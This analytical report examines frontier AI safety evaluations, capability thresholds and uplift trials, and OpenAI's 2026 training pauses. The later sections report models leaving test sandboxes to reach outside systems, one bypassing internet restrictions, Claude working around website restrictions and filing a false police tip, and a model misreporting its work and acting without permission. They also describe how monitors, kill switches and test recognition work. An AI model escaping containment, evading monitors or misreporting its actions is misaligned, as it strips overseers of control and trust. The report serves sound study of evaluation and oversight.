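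Weak elicitation is a bigger problem because extra attempts don't correct it. Suppose a model succeeds 0.1% of the time with simple prompts, but 20% of the time after fine-tuning that an attacker could afford. If testers made 300 attempts with simple prompts, there would be about a three in four chance that all of them failed. The testers would then report an upper limit of 1% on the success rate, which would be correct for simple prompts but 20 times too low for the fine-tuned model.

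In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts and keep the best. The company thought the risk of having seriously underestimated the model was low. A model might also behave differently if it suspects a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than earlier Claude models.

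The calculation is also of little use if the tasks don't match the threat. Three hundred failures at designing a weapon from scratch would be almost no evidence of whether a model could help someone copy a known one. Testers can rule out a danger more reliably by choosing tasks that are easier than the dangerous one but need the same skills, because a model that can't do the easier tasks is unlikely to manage the dangerous one.

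Anthropic used this approach for its AI research threshold in 2024. It would treat a model as below the threshold if the model couldn't independently do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This was much simpler than testing whether a model could replace a researcher, but it was useful only as long as models failed the test.

### The safety buffer

A test measures a model as it is now, and models keep improving until the next test. Developers can allow for this with a safety buffer, setting the warning threshold far enough below the dangerous level that a model that passes one test is unlikely to reach that level before the next.

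Anthropic's first policy measured the buffer in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase and aimed for the alarm to go off at one-sixth of the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model would be just under the alarm level at one test and at almost four times that level at the next. Its effective compute could then grow by a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) before it became dangerous. That margin had to cover any training that continued during testing, as well as later gains from better prompts and tools.

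If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. At the doubled pace it lasts about five. Neither is long enough to build a secure data centre. To cover a safeguard that takes 24 months, the buffer would have to be 81-fold (9 × 9) at the normal pace, or about 6,600-fold (81 × 81) at the doubled pace.

A developer also needs to know that its alarm goes off at one-sixth of the dangerous level. That takes a reliable curve linking computing power to the dangerous ability, which Anthropic didn't have. In October 2024, Anthropic said its tests in one area had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because abilities were still improving fairly smoothly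 with scale, but thought quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

In its 2024 policy, Anthropic replaced its fixed sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how models would do in the next round of tests. It also extended the time allowed before retesting an existing model from three months to six, because it had found that the shorter interval led teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. That reason is sensible, but a longer interval calls for a larger buffer, and Anthropic dropped its fixed buffer in the same update.

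The current policy has no fixed buffer either. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. At the doubled pace, effective compute would grow threefold in three months and ninefold in six, so growth between reports six months apart would exceed the original buffer.

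A forecast alone can trigger one of the policy's thresholds. The automated-research threshold applies if Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

### Anthropic's research threshold in 2026

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, which it has since redefined. It said that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

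Anthropic's risk report that month described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at a wide range of tasks that take a specialist hours. Anthropic still considered the model far from able to fully automate research, but the easier test from 2024 could no longer help much, so staff had to judge how much of a researcher's job the model could do.

Anthropic responded by making one safeguard apply whether or not a model has crossed the threshold. It promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 even though it didn't think that model had crossed the threshold. A company can do this when the safeguard is a report, but it is less likely to build an isolated data centre before it thinks a model has crossed the threshold.

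By November the threshold was a doubling in the pace of progress, which a company can at least try to measure. Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic's estimate for Claude Mythos 5.2 was 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 refits of the data, the result was 2 or higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's separate estimate was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

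Both intervals include 2, so the data neither establish a doubling nor rule one out. Anthropic still wrote in the model's system card (its published safety assessment) that it didn't believe use of the model had doubled its pace. thezvi objected that nobody could say this confidently from those numbers. The 2024 rule treated a threshold as passed if Anthropic couldn't rule it out, so under that rule the company would probably have had to accept the objection.

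METR's Ajeya Cotra also thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The day after it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated the prospectus for its stock market listing to say that it had met the threshold. In the passage thezvi quotes, the company says it based this decision on what it expects of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The prospectus is much stronger evidence than the second-hand press report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

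It is also a real case of a developer declaring a threshold met because of models it hadn't yet released. Anthropic had a numerical threshold and a long series of benchmark scores to extrapolate from, but the forecast still gave little warning because the measured pace was already close to double.

### The biology judgement on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has no comparable number for biology. Its threshold for new types of weapon depends on whether a model can substitute for rare experts. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as low "but with substantial uncertainty". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concluded "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold. The company kept the previous model's biological safeguards in place.

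In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold either. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult scientific problems, including one about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The results that thezvi quotes from the system card point in different directions:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.
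- Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it.
- No report, with this or any earlier model, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model still showed poor scientific judgement, such as overestimating how new a minor variation on existing work was.

The first two results suggest that the model saves experts a lot of time, although participants can only guess how they would have done without it. The other two suggest that it can't yet replace an expert, which is the ability the threshold concerns. Anthropic's conclusion is reasonable on this evidence, and thezvi agrees with it. But he doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance, because someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that now limit these models.

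The arithmetic of multi-step tasks supports his doubt. Suppose a project has 20 steps. A model has a 95% chance of getting each of the first 19 right, but only a 5% chance on the last, which requires good scientific judgement. It completes the project about 2% of the time. If a new training method raises the weak step to 95% as well, the success rate jumps to about 36%, although the other 19 skills haven't changed. Earlier tests of the whole project would give almost no warning of this jump. Testing scientific judgement separately would show how weak that step was, but not when someone would find a method to fix it.

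thezvi also complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what higher score would have triggered the threshold. In 2024, Anthropic itself saw value in naming the decisive results in advance, since this makes it harder to relax a standard under commercial pressure, though the thresholds may be somewhat crude. It abandoned fixed tests later that year because they could miss new risks or be too cautious. Without a stated result, though, nobody can work out how far the next model is from the threshold, or when to start on a safeguard that takes years.

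## Why do better evaluations take months or years?

When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on biology problems, participants had to guess how well they would have done without it. In an uplift study, researchers measure the difference by comparing people who do a task with a model's help to others who do it without. This is the most direct way to find out whether a model would help a novice make a weapon, but also one of the slowest.

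### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

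The five tasks together imitated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI. The main measure was the share of people who completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

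| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant, but the AI group did better on some finer measures. It successfully grew cells about six days sooner on average, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

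The data are compatible with anything from a three-quarters cut in the success rate for completing all three central tasks to a rise of more than two and a half times, so the main result doesn't show that the models were useless.

When participants asked for help assembling DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials, and a novice may not notice such errors. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show the steps rather than just describing them.

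The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. It was also harder in some ways, because they had only eight weeks, four hours of training in using AI, and nobody to ask for help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

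### How many people a trial needs

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. In a separate survey, experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both sets of predictions were far too high for novices. With real success rates near 6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

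For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. For a rise from 5% to 15%, n = 7.84 × 0.175 / 0.01, or about 140.

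| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | about 45 |
| 5% | 20% | about 70 |
| 5% | 15% | about 140 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |

A rise from 5% to 10% would double the number of novices who could do the work, which is a substantial effect for a dangerous skill. But a trial would need about 860 people to detect it reliably. If they all attended all 39 sessions, they would spend a combined total of about 134,000 hours in the laboratory.

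A sponsor with enough money could rent several laboratories and use them at the same time, so a larger trial needn't take longer. It would still take weeks, because novices need time to learn and cells need time to grow. Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies may need larger pilots, to estimate the success rate properly, or more time for participants. Both would add to the lead time, since a pilot has to finish before the main trial can start.

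### Results for older models

When the trial began, the strongest models available to participants included Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available with about two weeks left. Hong and colleagues published their results on February 18, 2026, almost six months after the last session, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

The models' time horizons, meaning the length of the software tasks they can handle, give a rough measure of the gap. In January 2026 METR put Opus 4 at 101 minutes and o3 at 121. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. So by the time the results came out, a leading model could handle tasks six or seven times as long as the models at the start of the trial could. Time horizons don't measure skill in biology, but the trial had tested much weaker models than Opus 4.6, so its careful results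 didn't directly show whether that model was safe to release.

Some uplift studies are much quicker. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Researchers randomly gave each participant either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

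A study like this can keep up with new models because each person needs only about a day of working time and a computer can score the result immediately. Comparing a new model with an old one also shows directly what the upgrade adds. But the pilot covered only one programming task and can't show how people would have done without AI. Biology also has few tasks that a novice can finish in a day and a computer can grade.

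Asking people how much a model helps them is even quicker. During METR's investigation at Anthropic, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated in interviews and informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. The laboratory trial gives a reason to distrust such estimates. During the trial, people with AI came to think less of its help, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

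### How tests wear out

Tests that don't involve human participants are faster to run, but they become uninformative once models can pass them. METR's time-horizon tests are the best-documented case. To build the first version, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on two existing task collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and on 66 new, shorter tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that most of the original tasks took its contractors eight hours or less. At about the same time, Opus 4.6 reached a 12-hour horizon.

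Replacing tasks that are no longer useful is slow. For its January update, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, and others let a model get a high score by cheating. The new set had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and had to estimate the times for the rest.

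According to a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, apparently from a METR researcher, timing people on HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years, and the set of timings was still incomplete. The writer expects the difficulty to grow exponentially as tasks get longer. Long tasks are also less realistic as tests, because most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't fully self-contained.

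Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that each take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. With enough money, a hundred people could do this in about a week. But hiring more people doesn't shorten each attempt, so timing someone on a month-long task takes a month.

Another problem is that some of those people will fail. METR averages only the times of the successful attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures would raise models' time horizons by 28 to 47%. When nobody succeeds at a task, METR has to use a rough estimate.

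The results become imprecise well before every task is too easy. Lee gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 because the model was solving so many of the hardest tasks. At one doubling every 3.6 months, going from 5 to 66 hours takes more than 13 months. A developer using the measurement to decide when to start on a slow safeguard could therefore be wrong by a year.

Decisions about the analysis also matter more. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. The January update had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, although the model hadn't changed. The software around a model also affects its score. In the January update, METR moved to Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and o3 did significantly worse on the same tasks than it had with METR's own software.

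Fithian (2026) raised doubts about the scale itself in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Progress from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A threshold set in hours needs checking against the tasks it is based on.

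### Work that is hard to score

Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, which makes testing cheap but leaves out much of what researchers do. In earlier work, METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. Code can pass every test and still be too badly written to use.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks of this kind. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

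Such tests take longer because experts have to read every answer. The experts may also disagree, so a careful test needs several of them per answer and a way to settle disputes. More money can pay for more grading, but the experts would still lack a shared standard for a good research idea. Sometimes the only way to find out whether an idea is good is to pursue it, which can take months.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam prefers records of real work. According to his analysis, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend would predict.

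Records of real use are better evidence about models that people already use, and they show that a benchmark can raise an alarm too early as well as too late. But a company collects them by giving staff access to the model, so they arrive after training and after some of the risks have begun. They also provide little evidence about weapons, because a company can't wait for attacks to find out how well its model helps attackers.

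### When a model recognises a test

A model that detects a test may behave well only because it is being tested, or do badly on purpose to hide an ability. Outputs from Claude Mythos 5.2 mentioned suspicion of being tested more often than those from earlier Claude models, so evaluators already face this problem in practice.

Suppose testers put a model in 300 situations where it could misbehave, and it never does. If it took all of them for real use, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of misbehaviour would be about 1%. But if it recognised 270 as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless of how it acts in real use, only the other 30 provide evidence, and the limit rises to nearly 10%. If it recognised all 300, the results provide no evidence about real use. Testers seldom know how many situations the model recognised, since it can suspect a test without mentioning it.

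Recognition does less damage to a positive result, since a model that completes a dangerous task has the ability either way.

Evaluators can look for the problem by reading what the model writes while it reasons. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning during a pre-release assessment. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, and it also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the results weren't misleading.

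This method depends on the developer's cooperation and on reasoning that reflects how the model reaches its decisions. METR thought it would take considerable work to extend the approach to more capable models. Building more realistic tests is another option, but designers have to find out how models recognized the old tests, and the next model may detect a clue that the last one missed. Each new model therefore needs new checks, even if the tests haven't changed.

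### From a test score to real harm

Even a perfect score on a test that the model can't recognize as a test is useful only if it predicts results outside the test. Leading models had already outperformed experts on written biology tests before the laboratory trial, but in the trial, novices with access to those models completed the central tasks no more often than novices without access.

One explanation, from Hong and colleagues, is that experts write the questions in these tests, using technical terms and including the details that matter. A novice may not know what to ask or which answer to doubt. The same model could therefore be much more useful to a trained biologist than to a beginner, and a single score can't show how useful it is to each. They also say there has been too little research on whether high scores lead to better laboratory work, citing the International AI Safety Report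 2026 among other sources.

One of METR's research aims, according to its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), is to better understand how benchmark scores relate to real-world capabilities.

Evaluators can't check their tests of whether an AI model could help someone make biological weapons against real outcomes, because attacks are very rare and experiments with real weapons would be dangerous and illegal. They have to use substitutes, such as harmless laboratory tasks, and argue that success at these would carry over to real weapons. More trials would show how accurately scores on written tests predict laboratory results, but experts would still have to judge what those results imply about a real attack.

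Evaluators also can't start developing a test for a danger until someone has thought of it. In *AI #197*, thezvi draws this lesson from the recent discoveries in cryptography, and expects AI to keep gaining abilities that people hadn't considered. Someone may first notice a new danger in a model that already exists.

### What outside evaluators need

Developers have an incentive not to find dangerous abilities. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had passed a threshold would have required costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company gave this incentive as a reason for rewriting the policy.

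Outsiders have less reason to overlook problems, but the new policy requires their review only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic argued that broader review wasn't feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them. In April 2026 Anthropic took a step in this direction by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports.

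METR, probably the best-known outside evaluator, has only about 30 people, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. Private philanthropies provide most of its funding. It takes no money from the major AI companies, but they give it free computing credits in exchange for help with testing their models. METR therefore needs the companies it assesses to provide computing power as well as access to their models.

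The investigation at Anthropic shows how much access a serious assessment requires. Rodriguez writes that METR saw internal test scores and data on how Anthropic trains its models, and interviewed the people who build them. The scores covered every model the company had made, including three stronger than any publicly available model.

Spies would also be interested in such information. If an evaluator keeps it on its own computers, it can be stolen from there too, so the evaluator also needs strong security. If the evaluator's staff work inside the developer's systems instead, the developer controls what they can see. Either way, the two sides have to agree on access, confidentiality and publication before testing can begin.

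With a common set of terms, evaluators wouldn't have to negotiate from scratch with every company. METR describes one attempt, a standard called AEF-1 that covers evaluators' independence and access. A developer still has to agree to the standard. The evaluator then has to find people who understand both AI and the danger in question, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

### What more money would change

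The laboratory trial took 34 weeks from its first session to publication, and participants were in the laboratory for only eight of them. On the time-horizon trend, the tasks that models can handle become about 4.5 times as long in that time. If a larger team had delivered the results two weeks after the last session, the trial would have taken ten weeks, and the tasks would have become only about 1.6 times as long.

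That may be achievable. Hong and colleagues wrote their analysis code before they learned who was in which group, and a developer doesn't have to wait for a polished paper. The developer would still need time beforehand to design the trial, get ethical approval and recruit people. A permanent laboratory with staff and an approved design could do much of that in advance.

Money would help less with work that has to happen in order. A team can't choose the size of its main trial until it has seen the pilot's results, or replace a faulty task until it has noticed the fault. Spending more can shorten the waits between these steps, but each step still takes time.

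Money helps least with the open research questions, such as how to tell whether a model has recognised a test without saying so, or how much the capability measured by a given score adds to the risk of an attack. More funding would let more people work on these questions, but nobody can say how many months it would take to answer them.

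## What happened when OpenAI paused training because its safeguards were not ready?

OpenAI halted some of its frontier training twice in 2026 because it judged that its safeguards weren't good enough for the models it was building. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never stopped any part of its development over safety before the first pause. Both pauses lasted weeks rather than years because engineers already knew how to build most of the missing safeguards.

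### The breach in July

In July, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test left their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could resume. In the weeks after the breach, it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

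| Date in 2026 | What happened | What stopped or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| July | Models reached Hugging Face's systems. | OpenAI stopped the riskiest research jobs. The two-week pause followed. |
| August 7 | OpenAI judged that its Astra model might have reached "Critical" cybersecurity capability. | Astra work had to meet stricter rules or stop. |
| August 18 | OpenAI announced the two-week pause. | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. |
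| August 28 | New safety and security requirements were in place. | The large run restarted. |
| September 20 | A model in training got limited internet access. | OpenAI stopped that run, and later all training and evaluation of its most capable models. |
| October 1 | OpenAI had added more safeguards. | Training resumed, but not for the model that got out. |

OpenAI has given slightly different accounts of why it paused. In August, according to Fortune, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the breach had made them more urgent. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the two-week pause followed the breach and was used to harden the training systems. Either way, the breach exposed weaknesses. Before July, OpenAI had mainly monitored frontier training runs and internal use of frontier models, and it hadn't covered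 every run in which a model used tools.

The finding about Astra also came late, since the model already existed when OpenAI tested it. But OpenAI took only 25 days to go from saying that Astra might be Critical to saying that it was. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Experts also tested the model against a well-protected browser and operating system. Testers can find out almost at once whether an attack on software works, which helps explain why this took weeks when the laboratory trial in biology took months.

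### The run that stayed on hold

The two-week pause had ended by August 18, but much of the work hadn't restarted. Forkast quotes Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, as saying that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI was using smaller training runs to see how its models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked.

OpenAI restarted the large run ten days later. The hold had lasted longer than the two-week pause, but at most about eight weeks, since the breach was in July. It is unclear whether OpenAI had delayed the start of the run or interrupted it partway, because the company called the run "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" it.

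Some smaller experimental training runs waited longest. OpenAI was still holding them back on September 1 and gave no reason. One likely reason is that experiments use many different pieces of code. In *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), OpenAI describes its research jobs as decentralised and frequently changing, so engineers may need almost as long to secure a minor experiment as a huge run. The stricter rules also applied to safety research, because it uses the same models and machines. OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to the new environments first.

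OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead, and by September it had some for Astra. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the breach and added decoys, which a model could attack instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests when it ran without its production safeguards, while Astra never tried. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI had focused on this kind of restraint when it trained Astra, so the result is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in situations that nobody had thought to train for.

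### The second pause

Twenty-three days after the large run restarted, on September 20, a research model in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI's safety case for this work assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

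The first assumption was wrong. The second was more accurate, since a human reviewer acknowledged an alert. But the run didn't stop automatically as it should have. This confused staff about whether it should stop at all, and they ended it manually about two and a half hours later. Under the procedure OpenAI had published in August, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that such an alert was false.

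OpenAI then extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. IT之家 reports that OpenAI counts the pause as 11 days, which is the time from the incident to October 1. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the extension to September 25, so most of the affected work may have stopped for about six days.

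Before resuming training, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap, and its testers had to try again to break the containment. The company added blocking controls at two independent layers. It also abandoned its training of the model that had got out, even though the training rewards had correctly penalised what the model did. Such a penalty comes only after the model has acted, so it can't replace containment while the model is still learning.

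### GPT-6.1 Astra

The week after it announced the second pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, which had been out for less than a month. GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't one of the models whose training OpenAI had paused. Zvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the new model had got worse in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

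Cancelling a release is a smaller step than stopping training, and OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further to build future models. Sam Altman called the cancellation part of normal business, saying the model wouldn't have been good for users. That is plausible, since few customers want an agent that misreports its own work.

More importantly, the case suggests that a developer may not be able to predict how aligned a model will be before training it. On September 1, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. The next version did worse on the same kind of measure, although the company was by then paying far more attention to alignment. A forecast based on the earlier model would have been wrong about the direction of change. OpenAI's tests caught the problem, but only once there was a trained model to test.

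### What OpenAI put in place

Some of the new safeguards were conditions for resuming work, and others followed over the next two months. The most basic was isolation. In August OpenAI redesigned its research network so that a single compromised job or service should not be enough to reach the internet. Since the September incident, it has also run models with restricted privileges inside virtual machines (simulated computers that separate a job from the real computer) and cut the whole cluster off from the internet. The rule against live internet access during frontier training will stay until safeguards improve, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*.

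OpenAI also made its monitoring wider and more elaborate. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff then take the full 30 minutes they are allowed to check it, a misbehaving model could continue for about an hour.

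OpenAI continually tests the containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. These tests have found misconfigurations and previously unknown software flaws. According to IANS, the testing continued after training resumed on October 1, so OpenAI may well have restarted its models before finding some of these problems.

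Control Room, the central system for stopping jobs, came last. OpenAI announced it on November 9, more than five weeks after the restart. Every research job gets an ID, and the shared software that runs the models checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. After someone revokes the ID, the job loses access to output from all models within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. Because the check is in the shared software, it works even when a researcher's own code is badly written.

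The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitoring system decides to stop the job. In September, that decision was the slow part, so a faster switch would have helped only if it had come with an automatic trigger or clearer instructions. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has not published independent test results for the system or figures on how often it has stopped a job or acted on a false alarm.

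Each research job in which a model acts as an agent now also needs an approved safety case. OpenAI published guidelines for these on September 28, during the second pause. They cover only reinforcement learning, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the requirements:

- people and AI agents review the training tasks, to remove those that reward cheating;
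- developers track how often a model recognises a test, and set a level at which this blocks the run;
- automated graders don't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its intentions there;
- records of what agents did go into storage that nobody can edit afterwards.

Zvi thought that OpenAI would be far ahead of current practice if it fully carried out the guidelines, but that they still wouldn't be a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He wanted an attempted escape to count as an incident even if the safeguards had stopped it. That seems right, because a developer would learn from the failed attempts that its safety depends entirely on those safeguards. He also wanted the board and the technical staff to be able to block a run, as well as the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

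### What the pauses cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring inference (running a model to produce output) takes about 20% as much computing as the inference itself. A company with 1,200 chips all doing monitored inference would need to use 200 of them to watch the other 1,000, and would lose about 17% of its output. The loss across a whole training run would be smaller, because part of the computing goes into updating the weights. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a sum.

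If METR's time-horizon trend continues, a developer that pauses for two weeks while its rivals keep going will find that their models can handle tasks about 9% longer than its own can. After eight weeks, the longest that the large run can have been on hold, the rivals' tasks would be a little over 40% longer. After 24 months, they would be a hundred times as long. OpenAI's willingness to accept the two smaller gaps is therefore only weak evidence that it would accept the largest.

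Some losses continue after a pause ends. Models learn to browse and use websites partly by practising on the live internet, and OpenAI's frontier models can no longer do that in training. The company also lost whatever it had spent on the model it abandoned.

### Anthropic's response

In August, Anthropic saw no need to pause training as OpenAI had. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic argued its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* says Anthropic cited its 186-page risk report in support.

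On October 9, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. At least one incident, in which Claude submitted a false tip to a police website, happened in July, before Anthropic argued that it didn't need to pause.

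Anthropic took a narrower step than OpenAI, changing the conditions under which it tests its models but not stopping their training. But the two developers reached much the same conclusion about containment within weeks of each other, each after finding that its models had already acted on systems outside the company. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes this as a problem for the whole field, with risks now emerging during development and progress outpacing several of the practices meant to manage them.

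Anthropic's delay of its next model is a better example of preparing in advance. Dario Amodei said that no specific incident prompted the delay of at least six weeks, and that it would last longer if progress on security and alignment was unsatisfactory by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts, and that the company alone decides when it is ready. The critic still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic's October prospectus disclosed one of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus gave protecting the weights from theft as a reason, which makes this the closest case so far to a training run waiting for one of the slow safeguards. But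 Anthropic's own deadline for most of its security hardening is July 2027, so six weeks can cover only a small part of that work.

### Who decided that it was safe to resume

OpenAI itself decided to resume training. It says its internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The four outside organisations that now assess its safeguards signed their agreements more than six weeks after the second restart. METR had investigated the Hugging Face breach before then, but that is different from approving a decision to resume training.

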